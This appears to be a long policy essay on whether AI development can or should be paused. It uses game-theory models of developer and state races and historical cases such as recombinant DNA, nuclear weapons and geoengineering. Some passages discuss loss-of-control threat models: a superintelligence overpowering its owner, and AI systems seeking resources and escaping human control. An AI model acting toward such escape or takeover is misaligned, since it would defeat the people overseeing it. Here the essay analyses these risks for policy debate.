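A rough calculation can compare the deaths caused by delaying AI with those a delay might prevent. About 60 million people die each year in a world of about 8 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths as soon as it arrived, so that a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths. The delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of AI killing everybody by about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion). This leaves out future generations, which would favour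 delay, and other disasters that AI might prevent, which would favour speed. People who put the risk at 10% or more may think a year's delay could easily achieve that reduction, but people who think the risk is tiny, or that researchers would learn little in the extra year, will not.

The objection that **authoritarian states would get there first** is strongest against a long pause that only democracies observe, weaker against a pause shorter than their lead, and irrelevant to one that binds every serious developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger in practice than Amodei suggests, especially since China would have to advance the frontier itself after catching up. Aguirre would add that an authoritarian government that lost control of its AI would also lose control of its country. That should make such a government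 cautious if it believes the warning, but one that doesn't believe it would still be a danger to others.

Both halting AI research and continuing it could concentrate power. A body that could shut down any large data centre in the world would have a great deal of power, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves guess that a permanent halt would require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. A halt could also protect the companies that already have the best models from competitors with better ones. But Aguirre expects unrestrained development to give a few private companies more power than nation states. Which path would concentrate power more therefore depends on how the halt is designed. A temporary halt limited to very large training runs would need much less power over ordinary people than a permanent ban on research.

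Amodei's third reason, his belief that people can build AI safely, underlies these disputes. If he is right, a long halt would mostly give up benefits. Otherwise, the benefits would not arrive and no state would gain from being first. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he holds this belief, or why he expects Anthropic to notice in time if it is false. The complaint is fair, because much of the case against a pause depends on that belief.

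### When belief in inevitability makes itself true

Critics also charge that people help to make AI unstoppable by saying that it is. They are sometimes right. Suppose that five companies can train frontier models, and that each would stop if it expected the other four to stop, but would otherwise race. If they all expect a race or all expect a halt, that is what will happen, even though their technology and preferences are the same in both cases.

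Suppose one of the five would continue whatever the others did. The others would then be right to expect a race, and being more optimistic would not prevent it. The charge therefore holds only where enough of the capable developers would stop if others did, and can find out whether the others have stopped. It is a weak objection to the claim that nobody can prevent AI for ever, because that claim depends on people who may not yet be born.

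Over time, the belief that AI research cannot be stopped also discourages governments from preparing to stop it. They don't pay for inspectors, treaties or tamper-resistant chips to enforce a ban they consider impossible, and without these the ban stays impossible. Grace complained in 2022 that even people who feared AI tended to dismiss slowing it down before they had thought much about how to do it. Opinion has changed since then, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. A government that had prepared would be much better able to act on such a change.

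Wrongly expecting rivals to stop can do damage too, because a government might give up its lead and get nothing in return. The remedy for false pessimism is therefore better information about what others would do.

The heads of AI companies have unusual influence here, because their rivals use their statements to predict what they will do. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* quotes Amodei describing the period ahead as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the race continuing, even if his concern is sincere. If he said he would accept a pause that bound every serious developer, his rivals would learn that at least one company would stop if the others had to. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if it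 bound them all. If so, Amodei objects mainly because he thinks a pause is undesirable, and he would not act differently if he became more hopeful that his rivals would stop.

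## Competition between companies and between states

Developers who would all prefer to slow down can still end up racing, because none can be sure what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. A developer may want to race even if it knows its rival has slowed down, or it may race only because it doesn't trust its rival to slow down too.

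### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 10, which could be profit or military power. Each can be careful or race. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 5. If only one races, it wins for certain. If both race, the chances are even again. But if the winner raced, there is a probability p of a disaster that destroys the prize and makes each developer lose D.

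If a developer's rival is racing, the developer cannot win by being careful but still suffers from any disaster, so its expected payoff is −pD. If it races too, its expected payoff is 5(1 − p) − pD. The developer bears the same risk of disaster either way, but racing gives it a chance at the prize, so racing is better by 5(1 − p), which is positive unless disaster is certain.

Against a careful rival, care yields 5 and racing yields 10(1 − p) − pD. Care is therefore at least as good when

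p ≥ 5/(10 + D).

If each developer loses 40 in a disaster, the threshold is 5/50, or 10%. The table shows developer A's expected payoffs above and below that threshold.

| A | B | A expects, p = 5% | A expects, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 5 | 5 |
| races | careful | 7.5 | 0 |
| careful | races | −2 | −8 |
| races | races | 2.75 | −4 |

At 5%, A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. They end up with 2.75 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a bare promise to be careful does little because each side gains by breaking it. At 20%, a developer that is sure its rival will be careful prefers to be careful too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both are careful and one where both race. Only doubt about the rival prevents the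 better outcome, so trust and verification, which means checking that the other party keeps to a limit, are enough to reach it.

A does not need to trust B completely. At 20%, A does better to be careful once it thinks B is at least 44% likely to be careful. At 12%, just above the line, A would have to be about 81% sure. Checks on a rival can therefore be fairly rough when the danger is great, but must be good when it is moderate.

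To avoid a race, the developers also have to agree about the danger. If A puts it at 5% and B at 20%, A will race regardless, and B will then race as well, even though it thinks racing is more dangerous than A does.

The example leaves out a great deal. With five equal developers, each expects only 2 if all are careful, and the line rises from 10% to 16%. The example also assumes that careful developers still reach the prize, only more safely, as with pacing or a short pause. In a halt nobody gets the prize, so care yields 0 and the line for two developers doubles from 10% to 20%. But two racers may also push each other into greater risks. If a second racer raised the danger from 20% to 30%, a developer would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced.

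Real developers also differ in ability, make repeated choices, and earn money while developing AI. People within a country have different aims, too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that American leaders face a presidential election every four years, which can reward short-term choices that harm the country later.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team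 does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, so cutting corners gains little, but a weak team can win by being reckless when µ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se. The cost is a greater chance of ruining a victory it would have had anyway, which is ε times 1/n. The two balance when

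s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both lead to fewer precautions. For µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
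| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team only has to stay ahead of the second-strongest, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. It can therefore take full precautions when its lead is large, but hardly any when a rival is close behind.

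The results have exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When both µ and enmity are low, public information can be safer than private information.

The result on information does not necessarily count against verification, even though verification works by telling rivals about each other. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to calculate how much risk to take. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Inspectors should probably report whether a rival is keeping to a limit, which helps build trust, without revealing the exact strength of its models, which is mostly useful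 for racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Unlike the teams in this model, states can attack each other. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, are also reasons to avoid such a race.

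The case for racing has two premises: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises for the sake of argument and conclude that three dangers follow.

The most immediate danger of an AI race is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. If China saw the United States approaching that ability, it would have reason to strike American data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. It could also try to hide the project, though one that large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would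 be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat its owner. It would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other states to copy it or interfere, and that would leave researchers very little time to work out how to control it.

Even a controlled system would concentrate power. The company, official or agency in charge would have the same advantage over the rest of its own country as the country had over its enemies, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end democracy in the United States.

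Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so, and even very imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The same paper describes a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that its rival will build it otherwise. That state would rationally go ahead. An agreement would change its decision only if it cut the chance of the rival building superintelligence to below 10%.

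Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a catastrophe can be worse than losing. Their formulas give two thresholds for the case where the states are equally strong, the winner takes everything, and skill mostly decides the result. Both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, they face a trust dilemma. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the weaker one races to catch up.

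Other researchers disagree about which kind of game this is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe it as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their colleague Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks which accumulate over time, such as misuse, could create conditions for cooperation. A blog post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates of disaster. This is sensible because much of the disagreement is about the size of the danger.

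The claim that an AI race could lead to war has drawn the most detailed doubts. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who also oppose a race, observe that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, and add that cyberattacks might not destroy the rival's programme. But they think leaders might risk war if it were visible that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

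The military advantage might also be smaller than both sides of the argument suppose. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. If they are right, war is less likely, but states also have much less reason to race.

A more damaging objection is that states and companies have ordinary reasons to build better AI. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy, which would make it easy to inspect. But in 2026 the leading companies earn money from each improvement, well before superintelligence. A government could fall into the trap without ever deciding to race. Their argument is strong against people who want to win the race because they expect superintelligence to dominate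 the world, but it gives a company that wants next year's sales less reason to stop.

### How large the leads are

The length of a lead matters because it is roughly how long the leader can spend on safety without falling behind. Amodei estimates the gap at a few months between American companies and usually no more than 6 to 12 months between American and Chinese models. He is well informed but has an interest in how governments see the race.

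A lead in months is usually the time between the leader first achieving a result on a test and a follower matching it. The length of the lead depends heavily on the test. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Alberto wrote in the same month that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance. Both could be right if Chinese models do well on everyday tasks but worse on the hardest ones.

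The same lead in months can also mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, roughly quadrupled in the six months to February 2026. At that pace, a model with a lead of 6 to 12 months could complete tasks 4 to 16 times as long as its rival could, though the margins of error are very wide.

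Comparisons of released models also miss models that companies use only internally, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Nor do they show how much a follower invented and how much it copied. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, extracting abilities from another company's model, usually by training on its answers. If copying explains much of the Chinese developers' speed, they would slow down once American developers did.

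The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, determines how long an ability stays with companies that a government can easily supervise. Neither of Amodei's estimates covers this gap. If Chinese developers publish models close to their best, open-weight models should trail the American frontier by about as much as Chinese models do, or 6 to 12 months by his figures. The gap is longer if they keep their best models private. An American pause longer than this gap would keep American companies from building what others could already download.

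AI companies lead one another by only a few months, so each has little time to slow down on its own, which helps to explain why their chief executives ask for coordination. Countries have more time. Amodei accepts an American slowdown only if it is no longer than the American lead over China, according to *ترامب يرفض فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. والصين في قلب السباق*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. But AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues stress, so the two governments could easily disagree about how long that lead is.

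### What Washington and Beijing said

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within two days of its publication on 12 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he thinks the prize is enormous, and he told an audience that the danger is "a hoax" and that robots will not take over the world. He also claimed that only China benefits from what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres.

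In the worked game, these views put the United States below the line, where racing is its best choice even if China is careful. Better inspections would not change that choice, because Trump's stated objection is not that China would cheat. He does take some dangers seriously, and in June he signed an order setting up tests of advanced models' hacking abilities, but Al Bayan notes that developers take part voluntarily and need no licence.

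David Sacks, who used to lead Trump's AI policy, told companies worried about their models to slow down on their own, and pointed out that they face huge liability claims if a product enables a damaging cyberattack. In effect, he denied that companies are in a dilemma, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has its own reason to be careful. This argument works for damage that a court can assess and a company can afford, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

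China officially favoured cooperation on AI and objected mainly to the terms of Amodei's proposed slowdown. Besides calling for slower progress, Amodei had asked Washington in his essay to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI.

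The worked game can represent this complaint. Suppose that chip controls would preserve the American lead, so that if both countries were careful, the United States could expect 8 and China only 2. With D still at 40, the United States would prefer care to racing alone once the danger reached 4%, but China only once it reached 16%. If both put the danger at 10%, the United States would keep the agreement and China would break it. The controls might also reduce China's chance of winning by racing, which would make it more willing to keep the agreement. But a proposal that asks China to slow down and stay behind is harder for it to accept than one that divides the benefits evenly.

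Chinese officials also acknowledge the danger. Al Bayan cites a Reuters investigation which found that, since 2024, Chinese safety frameworks have considered AI systems that seek more resources and abilities on their own and might escape human control. The minister of state security has warned that people could use advanced models to break into infrastructure and influence public opinion. If these documents reflect what China's leaders believe, their view may be closer to an assurance game than Trump's is. But public documents are weak evidence of this, because a government can warn about a risk and still decide to take it.

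In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a security company, says that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. He assumes that China is pushing ahead aggressively, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Some commentators point to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025 with more than $53 billion of investment, but that is one company's plan, not a national programme. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States would be racing against a country that had not entered the race, and might provoke it to join. The two governments have since agreed to a dialogue on AI, which at least lets each ask what the other intends.

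## Technologies that were halted, slowed or abandoned

Capable states and companies have left a fair number of valuable technologies alone, which counts against the claim that competition always forces people to build them. Most of the modern cases go back no more than about fifty years, so they are weak evidence on whether anyone could prevent advanced AI for ever, but they are more useful for judging whether anyone could delay it by ten years.

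### How researchers collected the cases

*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, then study a promising one. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three that they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Another 11 entries, including airships and fracking, are only plausible candidates.

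The legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses a looser definition in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), which covers delays and abandonments for any reason. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas lists about 160 candidates in all, many of which need further analysis.

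Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because both were compiled by looking for successes and nobody has made a matching list of failures. Maas thinks successes are probably undercounted, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't, and tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is plausible, but some of his cases may be technologies that did not work well enough. For example, he suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars early in the twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a lightly edited version of the essay, Maas adds that he does not yet think restraint is the right strategy for AI.

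AI Impacts also doubts whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies in its own cases. Infecting volunteers with covid to test vaccines might have brought them forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling the same vaccines a little earlier.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species, and to copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that the course's instructor contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment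 stop, and that Mertz gave it up. Two years later another of Berg's students, working with scientists outside the laboratory, copied animal genes in bacteria.

In July 1974, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. The request covered only two kinds of experiment, according to *Trust in Science*: those that put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and those that put DNA from animal viruses into it.

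About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA experiments under strict rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, issued guidelines that graded laboratories from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). The guidelines also graded the bacteria, and the middle grade required a strain so weak that on average only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

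Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withdraw its funding. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980, he lost part of his funding and for three years found it harder to get more. Commercial interests were the main thing that weakened the restraint. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

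The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, as experience showed that the dangers were small, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. In his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson writes that the rules made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they restricted the experiments that could have measured them.

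Scientists in one field stopped some of their most promising work for seven months and used the time to write rules that most people then followed. It is harder to know whether the rules would have lasted if the danger had been real, because the evidence of safety and the commercial interest emerged at about the same time.

### Edited embryos and mirror life

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that the resulting person can pass on. CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier in the 2010s. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, then a conference. Many countries also prohibit the practice by law.

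In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A few foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not made them public. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against such editing had failed to stop one determined person with ordinary equipment, but the punishment and the outrage probably discouraged others, and no wave of imitators followed. There was also little temptation to imitate him, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose one without it. In 2025 several American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing, so the norm may become harder to maintain.

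The most recent case is mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because these systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells.

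Scientists have since met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium. They disagree mainly about mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but which are also components of a mirror cell. Researchers have given up little so far by holding back, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The case shows that researchers can agree to stop before a technology exists, when Collingridge thought people usually know too little to act, but it does not yet show that they would keep the agreement once they could easily make a mirror cell.

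### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and at the same time began to expand its programme massively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A civilian company called Biopreparat, which made drugs and vaccines, served as cover. The Federation estimates that the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories at its peak. The programme continued into the 1990s.

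The convention has no formal system for checking compliance, as the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* points out, and Iraq broke it too. Without inspections, falsely accused states also had trouble proving their innocence. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg testified that the Soviet Union spent decades fabricating claims that the United States was using biological weapons.

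The convention had some value, since most states that could make such weapons apparently have not, and none openly defends having them. But the Soviet programme is the clearest example of how a large project can stay hidden. Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The buildings were not secret, but a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

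Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or at least considered. If nine remain, states abandoned about three-quarters of them. South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built.

Several things made this possible. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can look for. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to build any. The United States also offered allies such as South Korea and Taiwan protection, and pressed them to drop their nuclear weapons programmes. This matters for the argument that military competition forces every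 state to adopt a powerful technology, because an ally's weapons could partly replace a state's own.

States slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not halt their development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left, from acquiring them. It also did not stop the existing nuclear powers from building tens of thousands of warheads. More ambitious plans for international control had failed earlier. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a study of the years 1943 to 1951, which finds that radical plans won wide support, even from sceptics, but that secrecy and fears about security could quickly undermine that support.

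### Nuclear power

Civil nuclear power is one of the few established, profitable industries that governments have restrained. The nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how greatly the results varied by country. France, which had no oil, began building many reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from them. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany started building no new reactors after 1982, decided to give up nuclear power completely after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and closed its last plants in April 2023.

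The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and companies started almost none for decades afterwards. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with cheaper reactors for a fifth of the country's electricity could save about $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent up to 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. In Germany, closing half of the nuclear plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, against a benefit of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

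Restraint cannot explain all of the decline of American nuclear power. After Congress offered new subsidies in 2005, companies began four reactors, abandoned two and finished the others in 2023 and 2024, late and far over budget. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, blames technological complexity as well as government policy. But South Korea built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so the technology did not have to be so expensive. Opposition may also have kept American costs high by preventing companies from learning through repeated construction.

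Competition over AI is now weakening the restraint on nuclear power. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the nuclear regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are using the demand for AI to loosen nuclear rules, which could lead them to tolerate greater radiation risks. A restraint that lasted more than 40 years can weaken when a new use makes the technology more valuable.

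### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. These estimates are very uncertain because nobody has tried solar geoengineering. The possible harms include damage to the ozone layer and changes in rainfall.

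Climate scientists published little on solar geoengineering until 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, called for research, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Outdoor tests remained contentious, partly because opponents worried about what they would lead to. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, reports that an alliance of campaign groups stopped one test in Britain and that the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, stopped another in Sweden. Both tests would have had negligible physical effects.

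A few groups went ahead anyway. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* adds that some publicly visible experiments were cancelled while similar work continued less visibly. This is a problem for safety, because it penalises the researchers who are most open. By blocking small tests, opponents also prevent anyone from gathering the safety evidence they say is missing. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) find that interest is growing as the climate warms, so the temptation to go ahead is likely to increase.

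### The cases compared

The table gives rough ratings, and several are open to dispute.

| Technology | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Private profit | Military value | Agreement on the danger | Duration of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories, later many | Low | Low, later high | Possible | Moderate, then low | 7-month pause, then strict rules for a few years |
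| Biological weapons | Many states | Low | None | Disputed | High | Since 1972, with large secret breaches |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories | Low | Small so far | Little | High | Since about 2015, with one famous breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | High for making the fuel | Little | Very high | High | Slower spread since about 1970 |
| Nuclear power | Dozens of states | Very high | Moderate | Indirect | Low | Decades, in some countries only |
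| Outdoor solar geoengineering | Many for small tests | Low for small tests | Small so far | Little | Disputed | Since about 2010, with small breaches |
| Mirror life | None yet | Low | Small so far | Possible | High among those who have studied it | Since December 2024 |
| Frontier AI | A handful | High for sites, low for what they compute | Very high | High | Low | Brief pauses by single companies |

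No technology in the table with both high private profit and high military value was subject to a lasting worldwide halt. Restraints on highly profitable technologies were short or covered only some countries, and states limited the spread of militarily valuable technologies without giving them up. Agreement on the danger helped, but it didn't prevent the Soviet biological weapons programme. Being able to detect violations mattered most where somebody had a strong reason to cheat, which is why nuclear inspections achieved more than the unverified promises about biological weapons.

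These cases contradict the claim that people always build what is possible and useful. Dozens of states that could have built nuclear weapons went much longer than ten years without doing so. But a halt on frontier AI would face a worse combination of conditions than any of these restraints did.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

Frontier AI's physical requirements resemble those of the nuclear cases more than the biological ones, because its chips come from a few suppliers and its data centres are hard to hide. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the lessons of nuclear power will probably apply better to powerful AI if it needs large facilities and equipment that authorities can track. The paper also explains that safety regulators can resist enormous temptations because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit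 for approving something good. A body with the power to license training runs would probably be cautious for the same reason, as long as politicians did not interfere.

AI Impacts observes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but it may be hard to tell what a data centre is computing. In this respect AI is closer to Biopreparat's vaccine plants. Regulators would also have to supervise the development process, not just inspect the product. A comment on *What we’ve learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* compares this to drug development, and points out that a rule such as "at no point during training should the model be both capable and unsafe" would be hard to write precisely.

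The biggest difference between these technologies and AI is profit. Maas finds that actors gave up a technology more easily when it took long to develop, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features absent or weaker in AI. AI funding has also grown since AI Impacts compared its cases with a figure of about $100 billion a year. Anthropic alone raised more than that in November 2026. The $16 billion a year that Americans might save with cheaper reactors is slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

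AI is also easier to copy, since stolen model weights are ready to run, while a state that steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor. Because AI is useful in nearly every industry, many more people would lose from restraint than did when scientists postponed a few experiments in 1974. A taboo among researchers, like the one on geoengineering before 2006, is also unlikely to work because so many people have built careers in AI.

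A reader of the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objects that historical comparisons can miss new conditions. Such conditions do not always favour the pessimists. The same reader expects surveillance to become much cheaper, which would let governments enforce rules that were impractical in the past, though it would obviously reduce liberty.

How much failure people can tolerate may matter more than any of this. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most plants prevents most of the danger. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as successful as that on nuclear weapons, which nine states still have, might delay the disaster but would not prevent it. If the risk instead grows with the number of systems and how widely people use them, even imperfect restraint would prevent much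 of the harm.

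## Attempts to slow AI development since 2023

Campaigners, employees and eventually chief executives have asked AI developers to slow down since March 2023. As far as outsiders know, the early appeals did not stop any training runs. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks.

### Two appeals and a pledge

In the open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Neither happened. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, about four months later.

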